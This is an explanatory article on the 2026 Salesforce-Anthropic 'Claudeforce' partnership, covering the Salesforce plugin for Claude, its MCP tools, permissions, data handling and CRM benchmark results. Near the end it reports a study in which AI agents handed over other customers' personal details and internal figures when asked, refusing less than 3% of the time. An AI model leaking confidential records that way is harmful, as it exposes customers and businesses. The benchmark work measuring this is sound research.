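# Claudeforce: the August 2026 partnership between Salesforce and Anthropic

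## The two companies and the announcement of 26 August 2026

Claudeforce is a partnership between Salesforce, which sells software that businesses use to keep track of their customers, and Anthropic, the AI company that makes the assistant Claude. The firms announced it on 26 August 2026. Its first product, Salesforce in Claude, lets salespeople read and change their company's Salesforce records by typing requests to Claude, without opening Salesforce itself. The pairing seemed odd because, according to a CNBC report excerpted by Autobound (2026), a sales-data service, investors had been asking whether tools from Anthropic and its rival OpenAI would replace companies like Salesforce. This fear was nicknamed the SaaSpocalypse, after SaaS, or "software as a service", which customers rent over the internet, usually by subscription.

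### Salesforce

Salesforce is a San Francisco software company that Marc Benioff co-founded in 1999 and still runs. Its main product is customer relationship management (CRM) software, a shared database of everyone a company sells to. The database holds records for each customer firm, the people who work there, and each deal under way. A deal's record shows what it is worth, what stage it has reached, when the seller expects to close it, and the calls, emails and meetings so far. Salespeople call their open deals the pipeline, and managers use it to forecast revenue.

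Each customer adds its own rules to the records. A firm might block any discount above 20% until a manager approves it, or stop a seller in Paris from seeing accounts in Chicago. After ten or twenty years, a Salesforce system contains a great many records and rules, and much of the argument about Claudeforce is about how hard they would be to replace.

Salesforce has traditionally charged by the seat, which means a customer pays a subscription for each employee with a licence, however often that employee logs in. At a hypothetical price of $100 a month, a customer with 200 salespeople pays $240,000 a year. Salesforce (2026) reported revenue of $11.3 billion for the quarter that ended on 31 July 2026, of which $10.8 billion came from subscriptions and support. Not all of that comes from seats, but Salesforce built its business on them, so its shareholders worry about software that does a salesperson's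 work without a salesperson.

Salesforce also owns Slack, a workplace messaging service it bought in 2021. Employees write to each other in channels, which are ongoing conversations for a particular team, project or subject. Other programs can also post in channels and take instructions there. Slack has its own assistant, Slackbot.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until he left in 2021 to start Anthropic, according to *'Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has also committed itself to a public purpose. It uses the name "Claude" for both a family of large language models (programs that generate text after being trained on huge amounts of it) and the assistant that people talk to.

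Most of Anthropic's customers by revenue are other businesses, and they can buy in a few ways. A company can subscribe to the assistant for its staff, under a plan called Claude Enterprise. It can build Claude into its own software and pay by the token, a fragment of a word that serves as the unit of use. Or it can reach the same models through a cloud provider, for instance Amazon's Bedrock service, and Salesforce relies on that route for customers with strict rules about data. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's work on safety turned out to help with such buyers, because "businesses value trust and reliability". (Fortune also recorded an earlier clash between Amodei and Benioff, over Amodei's warnings that AI would cost people their jobs.)

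Besides its basic assistant, Anthropic makes Claude Code, which writes and repairs software from a programmer's command line. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released on 12 January 2026, does comparable work for people who are not programmers, and the Salesforce plugin runs inside it, according to Forrester's *Claudeforce the AI interface Salesforce never built*.

### Agents, MCP servers, skills and plugins

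An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using other software. For example, an agent asked to follow up on a stalled deal might look up the record, find the last email, draft a reply and enter a new closing date.

To do any of that, it needs a connection to the other software. An MCP server is a program that gives AI systems access to data and actions in a common format, the Model Context Protocol. According to the marketing trade site PPC Land, Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. The common format saves work because Salesforce can build one server for a set of records, and any assistant that supports the protocol can use it.

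A skill gives Claude written instructions for one kind of task, such as preparing for a customer call. A plugin is a package of skills and connections that a company adds to Claude in one step.

### From investment to partnership

Salesforce's venture capital arm first invested in Anthropic in 2023. The stake was worth about $5 billion by August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce is putting Claude at the centre of its products*. In September 2024 Salesforce unveiled Agentforce, its platform for building and running agents. Agentforce agents need a language model to do their reasoning, which Salesforce can buy from another company, so Anthropic could sell Salesforce access to its models as well as shares.

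Salesforce and Anthropic took their first large commercial step on 14 October 2025, when they announced a partnership for four regulated industries, namely finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and life sciences (Salesforce, 2025). Claude became a "preferred" model in Agentforce for those customers. Such firms often can't send client records to an outside AI company, so Amazon Bedrock hosted the models and Claude's traffic stayed within Salesforce's private section of the cloud, which Salesforce calls its trust boundary. CrowdStrike, a security company, and RBC Wealth Management were already using Claude this way, and RBC's financial advisers used it to prepare for client meetings.

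The October deal also covered Slack. Earlier that month the companies had launched an MCP server that let Claude read Slack channels, messages and files, and had made it possible for employees to use Claude from within Slack. Anthropic said in its announcement that the Slack connections were available immediately and that Claude in Agentforce was available to "select customers". Joint products for regulated industries were still under development, as was an integration that would bring Agentforce into Claude. Salesforce in Claude, which followed ten months later, appears to have developed from that integration.

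Several smaller steps came in between. Slackbot was running on Claude by mid-January 2026, according to a summary of a Benioff interview in TBPN Digest's *Marc Benioff on AgentForce, Slackbot* (2026). On 2 February, Salesforce (2026) announced that business information and actions from Slack and Agentforce would be usable inside Claude. In April it introduced Headless 360, a set of interfaces that let agents use the Salesforce platform without its screens. PPC Land notes that Parker Harris, another Salesforce founder, publicly asked at the time why anyone would ever log into Salesforce again.

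### The afternoon of 26 August

Salesforce posted its quarterly results on Wednesday, 26 August 2026, at 13:02 Pacific time, two minutes after the New York stock market closed. It posted the Claudeforce release at 13:05 (Salesforce, 2026), so investors had both documents before the earnings call began. Benioff drew on both during the call. *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’* (Millward, 2026) reports him saying that people had predicted AI models would eliminate the need for CRM, and "instead, they depend on it".

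Salesforce adds "force" to the names of many of its own products, but according to the CNBC report, it had never added the suffix to the name of another company's product before Claudeforce.

Benioff and Amodei gave CNBC a joint interview that week, sitting side by side, according to 凤凰网's *AI会冲垮软件业* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. Morgan, in *Anthropic Says It Won’t Destroy SaaS, But Is Salesforce Safe?*, also describes Amodei speaking alongside Benioff and quotes him from the broadcast: "We're not interested in destroying anyone." This interview was separate from two other joint appearances. Salesforce played a video conversation between the two chief executives immediately before the earnings call, according to Evans (2026), in *Marc Benioff’s Masterpiece*. In mid-September, Benioff interviewed Amodei at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, an event that ABC7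 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026) covered.

### Salesforce inside Claude

In its release, Salesforce (2026) divides the partnership into four strands, and only the first has a launch date. This strand is the plugin, Salesforce in Claude, which has 37 ready-made skills for salespeople. Selected pilot customers could use it immediately. Salesforce expected to open a public beta in September 2026 and to start adding skills late in the year.

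The plugin was new, but most customers could not yet use it on 26 August. Benioff wrote in the release, "Today, we're launching Claudeforce," but the availability notice further down describes a closed pilot. PPC Land noted the mismatch and said it matters to anyone planning a purchase. Salesforce advises customers in the small print to buy based on what is currently available.

On its product page, *Claudeforce*, Salesforce uses the name for the whole partnership and calls Salesforce in Claude its first product. The name also caused some confusion, as CNBC described Claudeforce as "launching as a plugin", which can suggest that the name refers only to the plugin. The product page marks a dozen areas "coming soon", including customer service, marketing, online shops and field repair crews. Even sales has this label, presumably because the plugin was still in its pilot.

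### Claude inside Salesforce

In the second part of the partnership, Claude does the reasoning inside Salesforce's own products. Most of this was in place before the announcement. Customers such as RBC had been using Claude in Agentforce since at least October 2025, although TechRadar's *Salesforce reveals 'Claudeforce' in major new Anthropic AI deal* describes it as "now" becoming available there. The arrangement with Amazon Bedrock and the trust boundary also dates back at least that far. Salesforce repeats its October 2025 claim that Anthropic was the first model provider fully integrated within that boundary.

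What had changed was Claude's standing in part of the range, and here the wording needs some care. Stan's article carries a summary line that makes Claude "the default reasoning model across Agentforce and Slack". Salesforce claimed less than that for Agentforce:

- Claude is the default in two products, Agentforce Vibes (a tool for writing software on the Salesforce platform) and Agentforce Coworker.
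- It is *a* reasoning model for the Atlas Reasoning Engine, the component that plans what an Agentforce agent does next.
- It is "available" in Agent Builder, where customers assemble their own agents.

The default model runs unless someone picks another. In April 2026 Salesforce said developers using the new version of Vibes could choose Anthropic's or OpenAI's tools for a given job, and the August release doesn't withdraw that choice. PPC Land argues that the default still matters commercially because companies rarely change the defaults in their software. That seems right in general, but the release gives no usage figures comparing Claude with other models that would show how much the default matters in Agentforce.

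### Claude in Slack

The claim for Slack is broader, with Claude described as the default model for the whole service. Claude powers Slackbot and also appears as Claude Tag, an AI teammate that colleagues can bring into a thread and give work to. Anthropic is also a founding partner of Slack Code, which gives teams and agents shared channels for writing and reviewing software.

Much of this also predates August. Slackbot had run on Claude for months, and Salesforce's product page lists Claude Tag among the things the two companies built before Claudeforce. The blanket default is newer, but it's hard to say how new, because Salesforce described it in the present tense and gave no date for when customers would get it. A business using Slack in late August could not tell from the announcement whether its own workspace was about to change.

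### Each company as the other's customer

The fourth part of the partnership covers what the companies buy from each other. Anthropic uses Salesforce as its "preferred" CRM and Slack as its preferred place for internal teamwork, while Salesforce's engineers use Claude Code as their default coding tool.

Each company was already using the other's products by the time of their October 2025 partnership. Salesforce was introducing Claude Code across its engineering organisation. Anthropic, which by Salesforce's account had grown from a handful of employees to thousands in under two years, was running its sales team on Slack and Agentforce Sales. In the August release, Salesforce promises to offer Claude Code and Claude Enterprise to everyone on its staff who writes software or does office work, but gives no date. Neither company disclosed what the contracts are worth, how long they run, whether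 they include minimum purchases, or whether any part of the arrangement is exclusive.

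## How the Salesforce plugin works inside Claude

When a seller types a request in Claude Cowork, Claude works out what it involves, and Salesforce supplies the records and makes any changes to them. Patrick Stokes, Salesforce's president of applications and marketing, described the steps in an interview for *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude* (Nuñez, 2026). Claude first checks whether any of its skills covers the task. If one does, Claude follows its instructions, calling Salesforce's MCP server whenever it needs to read or change a record. The server has the same access as the seller, so Claude can't open a deal that the seller can't open in Salesforce.

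### One request from start to finish

The seller, customer and figures in this illustration are made up, but the steps follow Stokes's description.

Maria sells warehouse software and has 40 open deals that should close by 31 December. She asks Claude which of them are most likely to slip into the next quarter. (A sample prompt in Anthropic's *Salesforce*, a page that introduces the connection to users, is similar. It asks for a summary of the deals closing this quarter, with the stalled ones flagged.)

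1. Claude looks through the plugin's skills, finds one named "pipeline-review" and reads it. The instructions might be to compare each deal's closing date with the date of the last contact, and to look for deals that have sat at one stage for unusually long.
2. Claude asks the MCP server for Maria's open deals. Salesforce returns 40 records with their values, stages, closing dates and recent activity.
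3. Claude compares the records and picks out three deals. One is an $80,000 sale to a grocery chain, due to close on 18 December. The chain has not answered two emails since a meeting on 5 November.
4. Maria knows that the chain's buyer is on leave until the new year. She asks Claude to move the closing date to 29 January and record the reason.
5. Claude shows her the proposed change. Once she approves it, Claude sends it to the MCP server, and Salesforce checks it against Maria's permissions and her company's rules before saving it.
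6. Salesforce returns a confirmation, or an error if a rule blocks the change, and Claude passes the result on to Maria.

Unlike the other steps, the third requires judgement. Salesforce can look up exact closing dates, but Claude has to assess which deals are "most likely to slip", and it could rank the same 40 deals differently if Maria asked again. Maria also knew something that was not in any record.

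Maria's approval in the fifth step is based on Anthropic's post announcing the plugin's beta. *Salesforce in Claude* says Claude updates Salesforce once the seller approves. Salesforce describes the approval step more loosely. It said in its August release that sellers and agents could "automate pipeline updates", and it tells customers on its product page that they control how much autonomy Claude has when it changes records. A company could presumably let Claude log a phone call without asking, for example, but require approval to change a deal's value.

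### Four tools instead of thousands

Salesforce runs several MCP servers. The plugin most likely uses the Headless 360 MCP server, because Salesforce says the plugin connects through Headless 360, and Anthropic's *Salesforce* entry in Claude's connector directory lists that server's tools.

Here, a tool is one action that an MCP server offers to an AI system. Salesforce has thousands of features and decided against making each one a tool. In Salesforce's *Announcing the Headless 360 MCP Server Beta* (2026), Tyson Read, who manages the product, explains that a model would have to read thousands of tool descriptions to find the right one, which would take time and use up tokens before any work began. At a hypothetical 100 tokens per description, 4,000 tools would take up 400,000 tokens, and every feature Salesforce added would increase the total.

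The server has four tools instead, which Salesforce's *Headless 360 MCP Server (Beta)* sets out in detail:

| Tool | What Claude sends | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | A description of the task in ordinary words | The server searches a library of operations and returns the closest matches, ten by default and fifty at most |
| Describe | The identifier of one operation | The server returns the details Claude needs to run it, including the order of any steps |
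| Dispatch | A complete instruction | Salesforce checks the user's access and runs the operation, which can create, change or delete data |
| Dispatch (Read-Only) | A request for information | Salesforce returns the information and changes nothing |

Claude would use Discover to find the operation that searches records, Describe to learn what to send, and Dispatch (Read-Only) to run the search for Maria's deals. It would use Dispatch to change the closing date. Having separate tools for reading and changing records is useful because many assistants let people set restrictions for each tool. Maria's company could let Claude read freely but make it ask before every change.

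Describe matters most when a task has several parts. Read gives the example of an administrator who wants Salesforce to notify a program on Amazon's cloud whenever someone changes a customer's account record. Discover finds three relevant features. The agent learns from Describe that it must create a stored login for Amazon before creating the relay that sends the notices, and it runs the operations in that order. Without the agent, the administrator would have had to click through three settings screens.

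The drawback of this design is that a simple update may take three calls where a dedicated tool would have needed one. The extra calls could increase both the waiting time and the customer's bill, since Salesforce charges for this kind of access by use.

Salesforce uses the word "skill" both for the 37 sales skills in the plugin and for the operations in the server's library. A skill in the library lets Claude carry out an operation in Salesforce, such as changing a field. A sales skill gives Claude instructions for a piece of sales work, which may involve many such operations. The server launched in July 2026 with roughly 100 skills in its library, most of them for administrators' jobs such as creating users and resetting passwords. Salesforce wrote them with help from AI, using an internal program called the Headless 360 Factory. The program scans Salesforce's settings screens for features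 agents can't reach and generates the missing connections, which Salesforce's product teams then review. Salesforce said it was creating thousands more skills for the library.

### What the 37 sales skills cover

On its product page, Salesforce says the skills cover selling "from prospecting to close", and its graphics give the names of 15 of them:

- **Planning:** daily-briefing, pipeline-review and forecast-narrative.
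- **Winning a deal:** stakeholder-map, close-plan and handle-objection.
- **Looking after customers and leads:** account-plan, customer-health and lead-triage.
- **Meetings:** call-prep, schedule-meeting and summarize-conversation-transcript.
- **Keeping records in order:** log-activity, win-loss-review and sfdc-hygiene-check.

The daily briefing lists what changed overnight, which deals are at risk and what to do first. The stakeholder map presumably shows who on the customer's side has a say in the purchase. "SFDC" is a common abbreviation for Salesforce, so the hygiene check probably looks for missing or outdated Salesforce records, such as a deal whose closing date has passed.

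Claude could attempt most of these jobs with only a connection to Salesforce. Its training covers pipeline reviews in general terms, and the MCP server would give it the records. But it would have to choose each time which records to fetch, what counts as a warning sign and how to lay out the answer. A skill fixes some of those choices in advance, so two sellers who ask for a pipeline review should get roughly similar reviews. Sellers also don't have to write a long, careful prompt, which many of them would not do.

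The quality of the plugin therefore depends a good deal on how well Salesforce and Anthropic wrote the instructions. Salesforce says the two companies built the skills together to use Claude's particular abilities, and that the skills are more than generic prompts attached to a database. PPC Land notes that the release gives no evidence for this. Salesforce also says the skills give each seller "an AI CRO", or chief revenue officer, the executive in charge of a company's sales. Apex Hours' *Claudeforce Explained*, written for people who work with Salesforce's software, calls that label "a bit much" but adds that sales teams really do these tasks by hand every week. This seems fair, since call notes and account summaries take up a lot of a seller's time, but a chief revenue officer also hires people, sets targets and decides which markets to enter.

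### Setting it up

An administrator connects the plugin to the company's Salesforce system once and manages logins and permissions centrally. According to Salesforce, every seller can then use it from the first day without setting anything up.

Connecting Claude to Salesforce without the plugin takes more work. Salesforce's *Standard MCP Servers Reference* says the company's ready-made servers are off until an administrator enables them. For the Headless 360 server, the administrator must also register the outside assistant as an approved application, and someone has to install and configure the assistant so it can log in. For a sales team of 200, ten minutes of setup help per person would take more than 33 hours in total.

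Everyone uses the same connection, but Salesforce's servers authenticate each user separately, so when Maria changes a deal, Salesforce records the change under her name.

When a seller first opens the plugin, Claude reads what it can find in Salesforce, Slack and any other source the seller has connected, such as email. It then builds a dashboard of the seller's accounts, pipeline and current figures. Maria's dashboard might list her 40 deals and show, next to the grocery chain's, a Slack message from a colleague saying the chain is also talking to a competitor. In Salesforce alone, she would see this only if someone had copied it into the deal's record.

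PPC Land notes that Claude generates these views as it goes instead of filling in a fixed template. Forrester's analysts like the deal because it frees sellers from the CRM's predefined screens and workflows. An advantage of fixed screens is that everyone sees the same thing. A sales manager reviewing the quarter with ten sellers may find it harder if each has a different dashboard, and may still prefer to run that meeting from Salesforce.

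### Headless 360 and AIforce

For most of its history, Salesforce designed its product for people looking at a screen. Programmers could reach the data in other ways, but many features existed only as buttons and forms. Salesforce built Headless 360 to open those features to agents too. ("Headless" is programmers' slang for software that runs without a screen.)

Winkelmeyer (2026), in *What Salesforce Headless 360 Means For Developers*, says Headless 360 makes every major Salesforce capability available through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another; through the command line, where programmers type instructions; and as an MCP tool, which Claude uses. Apex Hours' *Salesforce Headless 360 Hands-On* describes the APIs as a long-standing foundation that the MCP servers call in the background. So Headless 360 partly repackages connections that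 Salesforce had offered for years, in a format that an AI system can use without custom programming.

Nuñez dates its launch to March 2026, at Salesforce's TDX developer conference, but PPC Land puts the conference in April. April is more likely, since Salesforce says its first hosted MCP servers (run on Salesforce's own computers) became generally available that month. The Headless 360 MCP server, with its four tools, followed as a beta in early July. The connection the plugin probably relies on was therefore less than two months old when Salesforce and Anthropic announced Claudeforce.

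AIforce is harder to define because its description overlaps with that of Headless 360. Salesforce introduced the name in the August release as a "trusted enterprise harness" that brings business data and workflows to any agent through MCP servers, APIs and command-line tools. In AI, a harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and limits their use. Headless 360 also consists of MCP servers, APIs and command-line tools. In the release, Salesforce credits AIforce with making the plugin possible, but on the product page it explains the plugin's connection through Headless 360. Benioff, in his statement in the release, lists both as things that Claudeforce runs on.

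AIforce is most likely the broader name for everything Salesforce gives to outside agents, with Headless 360 supplying the connections. The distinction may also be largely branding. Headless 360 is more concrete for customers because it has technical documentation and a server that an administrator can switch on.

The capabilities behind the plugin aren't exclusive to Claude. Salesforce says any developer can build on them, and presents Claudeforce as the ready-made version for sellers. Claude's directory also has a connector for HubSpot, a competing CRM.

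### Where the idea came from

Stokes told Nuñez that the plugin grew out of what customers did with Headless 360. Many rushed to connect Salesforce's MCP servers to AI assistants, and Claude "rose to the top" as their choice. But every employee had to know what an MCP server was, find the right one and connect it, and the company had to make sure the assistant respected each person's permissions. Programmers could manage this, but most salespeople had never heard of MCP.

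Salesforce took the problem to Anthropic and learned that Anthropic's employees were already using Salesforce "pretty much exclusively through Claude", with skills and MCP servers they had built themselves. The two companies decided to turn this setup into a product. On its product page, Salesforce also credits its own sellers, and says people at both companies were writing skills and handling logins by hand, one user at a time.

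The two versions are compatible, and the story is believable, since Anthropic was already a Salesforce customer with a fast-growing sales team. But the idea of bringing Salesforce's software into Claude is somewhat older than Stokes's account suggests. The companies promised such an integration in October 2025, before Headless 360 existed. Anthropic's employees seem to have come up with the form it took, a bundle of written skills on top of an MCP connection.

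Stokes gave no figures for how many customers had connected an assistant, or how many of those had chosen Claude, and he was promoting a Claude product. Anthropic's sellers are also unusual users, because when a skill goes wrong they can probably find a colleague who can fix it. Their experience shows that people can run a sales operation this way, but a seller at an insurance company might find it harder.

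### "10,000 clicks" and 30 seconds

Stokes also described how a seller decides each morning which deals to work on. In Salesforce, the seller opens a list, clicks into each record, reads through the past calls and meetings, and keeps it all in mind while making a plan. Stokes told Nuñez that this was "like 10,000 clicks", and that Claude could do the same work in "like 30 seconds". Nuñez introduces the comparison as an example of the productivity gain Salesforce is betting on, so it is a company's claim and not a measurement.

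The figure of 10,000 clicks can't be literal. At one click per second, they would take two hours and 47 minutes, with no time to read anything. Maria, who has 40 deals, would have to click 250 times on each one. Ten clicks per deal, or 400 in all, would be more realistic, and she would spend most of her morning reading.

Claude could plausibly produce an answer in thirty seconds, but that figure leaves out the time Maria needs to read and check the answer. She still saves a lot of time if she opens only the records of the three deals Claude picked out instead of all 40, but very little if she doesn't trust the ranking and goes through the other 37 as well. The time saved depends mainly on how often Claude is right and how quickly sellers learn when to rely on it.

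The companies have published little evidence of how much the plugin helps sellers. Anthropic says sellers often spend hours of their day preparing for meetings and following up on them, but it doesn't say how much of that time the plugin saves. In a testimonial on the product page, Salesforce's own chief revenue officer, Alexa Vignone, says her sellers now start the day with the pipeline review already done, and that she has never seen sales staff ask for access to new software so fast. She gives no numbers. The August release includes a figure for hours saved, but it is for Slackbot, not the plugin.

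Accounts from sellers outside the two companies are hard to find, which is unsurprising given that the product was in a closed pilot until mid-September. A convincing test would time the same sellers on the same tasks with and without the plugin, include the time spent checking Claude's work, and count the mistakes left in the finished work.

### The beta and what has followed

Anthropic released the plugin in beta on 15 September 2026, the first day of Dreamforce, on the schedule the companies had given in August. The beta had the same 37 skills as the pilot. Anthropic said they covered the daily work of account executives, the salespeople who handle deals with particular customers.

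Anthropic listed the announcement under its Claude Enterprise plan. A customer also needs a suitable Salesforce subscription. Apex Hours reports that Salesforce's hosted MCP servers are available on Enterprise Edition and above, and on the Developer Edition that programmers use for testing. The plugin probably has the same requirement, in which case small businesses on Salesforce's cheaper editions would have to upgrade to use it.

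The Headless 360 MCP server was in beta too. Salesforce offers it under separate terms for beta services and lets customers decide whether to try it. It advises them to have the assistant ask for approval before it changes or deletes data, and to test configuration changes in a copy of their system first. In Claude's directory, Anthropic warns that it can't verify whether other developers' tools will work as intended. A company that adopted the plugin in the autumn of 2026 was therefore probably relying on two unfinished products, one from Salesforce and one from Anthropic.

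Claude's directory still listed the Salesforce connector as a beta on 21 October. Neither company appears to have announced a full release of the plugin by early December.

Skills for other departments also seem not to have launched yet. Nuñez reported in August that these would start to arrive in the third quarter, but Salesforce said only that more skills would begin launching in "late 2026". On 2 December, Salesforce (2026) announced a plugin with skills for marketing and revenue operations as well as sales, but it was for ChatGPT.

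In the meantime, people outside sales can use Claude's basic connection to Salesforce. Anthropic's page includes sample prompts for summarising a customer's open support cases and creating a marketing campaign for a product launch. Support and marketing staff don't have ready-made instructions like the ones sellers get, so they have to explain to Claude how they want the work done or write their own skills.

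## Permissions, business rules and the errors they do not catch

The plugin's main safety assurance, according to what Stokes told Nuñez, is that Claude works with the seller's own permissions. Salesforce adds that every change goes through its platform, so a company's rules still apply. The technical documentation supports both claims, but they cover less than a buyer might assume, because Claude can make a wrong change that every rule allows.

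### What Salesforce checks

Salesforce permissions can cover a whole type of record, a single field or individual records, and all three apply to every call Claude makes, according to Salesforce's *Security Best Practices*. Maria's employer might let her view deals but not staff contracts, hide the profit margin on each deal, and limit her to customers in her own region. If she asks Claude about an account that belongs to Tom, who covers another region, the server returns nothing for Claude to summarise. Her wording makes no difference, because Salesforce checks her permissions before it releases any data.

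Inherited permissions depend on each person having their own login. In a June guide for developers, Salesforce (2026) explains that its hosted servers don't accept a shared service account, which it calls an "anti-pattern". Claude Tag, the AI teammate in Slack, does use a shared service account. Anthropic has customers connect it to Salesforce with its own credential, so the assurance about inherited permissions doesn't apply to it.

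Changes are also subject to the company's business rules. Apex Hours points out that Salesforce handles an update from Claude like any other, so validation rules (tests a record must pass before Salesforce saves it), automated workflows and the company's own code all run as usual. Suppose Maria's firm requires a manager's approval for any discount above 20%, and she asks Claude to give the grocery chain 25% off. Salesforce won't save the change. Claude can explain why or draft a note to her manager, but it can't skip the approval.

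Having Salesforce enforce a business rule is much safer than telling Claude to follow it, because Salesforce runs the same test every time, while a language model may overlook an instruction in a long conversation.

But Salesforce can only enforce rules that someone has built into it. If the 20% limit appears only in the sales handbook, a larger discount will go through. Other rules are built into the screens that employees use. A bank might lead its sellers through a fixed series of forms, with a compliance question they must answer before moving on. Claude doesn't use those forms, so it wouldn't encounter the question.

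That may be why Forrester tells firms in regulated industries with "compliance-driven selling motions" to hold off for now. Its analysts expect that Claude won't follow workflows tuned for compliance without more work on the skills and server calls. Salesforce says it routes Claude's actions through its platform "to help ensure" that business rules are always enforced. Both can be right, since a rule that runs whenever anyone saves a record will apply to Claude, but a procedure built into a sequence of screens may not. Before connecting Claude, a regulated firm would need to find out which of its controls run on every save and which depend on the screens.

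### Changes that pass every check

Say the grocery chain has two open deals with Maria, the $80,000 warehouse system and a $12,000 support contract, both due in December. She asks Claude to move "the grocery deal" to 29 January, and it moves the support contract. Both deals are hers and the date is valid, so Salesforce saves the change. Her December forecast now counts the $80,000 deal instead of the $12,000 one, so it is $68,000 too high.

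Summaries have even less protection, because writing one changes nothing in Salesforce, so no validation rule runs. If a customer writes that they could accept the price with free delivery, and Claude reports that they have accepted the price, only someone who reads the email will notice the error.

Maria's approval is the main safeguard against the first kind of mistake. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, Cowork users must by default approve, for each task, any tools that can change data, and they can skip this only if an administrator changes a setting. Because approval is per task, one approval might cover several changes. Salesforce can also label a tool as destructive to signal that an assistant should ask first, but it warns that not every assistant will act on the label. And people get used to approving things, so a seller who has seen thirty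 correct updates in a row will probably not read the next one very closely.

When a mistake gets through, the company has a reasonable chance of tracing it. Salesforce's log shows that the change was made under Maria's name and came through an MCP server. *Anthropic's Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a beta service that gives a company's compliance staff the prompts, replies and tool calls from each session. With both records, the company could work out whether Maria named the wrong deal or Claude picked it.

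### Access that was too broad to begin with

Salesforce systems tend to accumulate permissions that nobody remembers granting. An employee who moved from finance to sales three years ago, for example, may still be able to open every customer's payment history. Claude makes that access easier to use, because the employee can ask which customers pay late without knowing where to look in Salesforce.

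Forrester expects the plugin to create new power users who query the server heavily, some of them hoping to see data they shouldn't. It advises companies to be ready to shut such queries down. The server won't give users anything beyond their permissions, so the risk is permissions that are already too loose. Apex Hours makes the same argument and calls a permissions audit the most valuable preparation for a pilot. It adds that the plugin's first run, when Claude builds the seller's dashboard, accesses everything the connection can reach.

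Salesforce tells customers on its product page that there is "nothing to re-audit". This is true in the narrow sense that the plugin grants no new permissions, but that helps only if the existing ones were right, as TechInformed also notes. Customers would do better to follow Salesforce's more cautious advice to developers, which is to start with the most restrictive setup that works, review permissions regularly and remove any that people no longer need.

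Some companies may want Claude to see less than the seller does. They can't do this by tightening the seller's permissions, because that would also restrict what the seller sees in Salesforce itself. Salesforce suggests using a read-only server, prepared queries that return a fixed subset of the data, or custom tools with their own checks. It isn't clear how many of the plugin's 37 skills would still work with these options.

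### Where the customer's data goes

Permissions settle which records Claude can fetch. Where the data goes next depends on which half of the partnership the customer is using.

Data stays within Salesforce's trust boundary when Claude works inside Agentforce, under the Amazon Bedrock arrangement that Salesforce (2025) announced. Salesforce does not promise the same for the plugin in the August 2026 release.

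Anthropic's documents suggest that the promise would not hold there. The plugin runs in Claude Cowork, whose sessions run either on Anthropic's infrastructure or on the user's computer. Even when a session runs on Maria's laptop, the language model does not, so the contents of her records must go to a server outside Salesforce. A bank that approved Claude in Agentforce because client data stayed inside the boundary should decide separately whether to approve the plugin.

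Cowork keeps the history of a local session on the seller's computer, where administrators can't centrally manage or delete it, and saves cloud sessions to the seller's Claude account. Claude Enterprise customers get local sessions unless they switch on the cloud version. Either way, a company that deletes a customer's details from Salesforce may still have some of them in old conversations. For healthcare companies, Anthropic's agreement on US patient data covers only specially configured local Cowork sessions.

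Salesforce advertises "zero data retention on Sonnet, Opus and Haiku", three of Anthropic's model families, which means Anthropic does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. Fable, Anthropic's more capable family, is not on the list. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for Fable, so that safety systems can look for misuse that is only visible across many requests. It also rules out zero retention for any Claude Enterprise organisation whose members can use Fable. A company that gave Fable to its programmers could therefore lose zero retention for its sellers, even if the sellers only used Opus.

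These terms were still changing in the autumn. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic had met resistance from banks, hospitals and law firms. In September, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. The word "drops" in the title slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic still applied the 30-day default to Fable 5.2 in November, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers until the new system was available to them.

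Anthropic doesn't train its models on business customers' prompts or answers by default, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* Sellers are most likely to trigger an exception by using the feedback button. If Maria clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The stored conversation excludes the raw content that Claude fetched through connectors, but includes anything Maria copied into the chat and presumably Claude's summaries of her records. An administrator can turn the button off.

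### How often AI gets CRM work right

Salesforce's permissions and business rules don't catch every mistake, so a buyer needs to know how often Claude makes the kind they miss. Neither company appears to have published an error rate for the plugin, but Salesforce's researchers have tested AI models on CRM work more generally.

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), the best-known of these tests, filled two Salesforce systems with the records of made-up companies, one selling to businesses and the other to consumers. For each company, it had 100 questions for each of 19 tasks, such as sending a support case to the right queue or finding an invalid combination of products in a quote. In the single-turn version, the agent got the whole request at once. In the multi-turn version, another AI model played a user who revealed the details bit by bit, so the agent had to ask for what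 was missing.

The best of the nine models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded on 58% of single-turn tasks at the consumer company and 54% at the other. In the multi-turn version, its success rates were 30% and 35%, respectively. The researchers read 20 of its failed conversations and found that in nine it had never collected all the information it needed.

The researchers also tested whether the agents would keep secrets by asking for other customers' personal details, internal sales figures and unpublished company rules. The agents should have refused all of these requests, but every model refused less than 3% of the time. When the researchers added explicit instructions about confidentiality, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24% of single-turn requests, but its success on ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 39% to 33%. This is a good argument for inherited permissions, because a model that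 fails to follow confidentiality instructions still can't reveal a record it never received.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, and the nine models did not include Claude. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Salesforce's own model, reports results on 97 multi-turn tasks in sales, marketing, service and shop management. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each completed 91% of the tasks, and Koa completed 87%.

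*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a larger test also from Salesforce, was published in October and did include Claude. It has 555 tasks, and a system passes one only if it meets every condition set for that task. These can include taking the right actions in the right order, giving the user a correct answer and leaving other records alone. The sixteen systems passed between 64% and 84% of the tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first, and Claude Opus 5 was second with 82.7%. The newer systems did far better than those tested in 2025, even though they had to change records as well as look things up. The tasks differ between the two tests, so the gap between 58% and 84% isn't an exact measure of progress.

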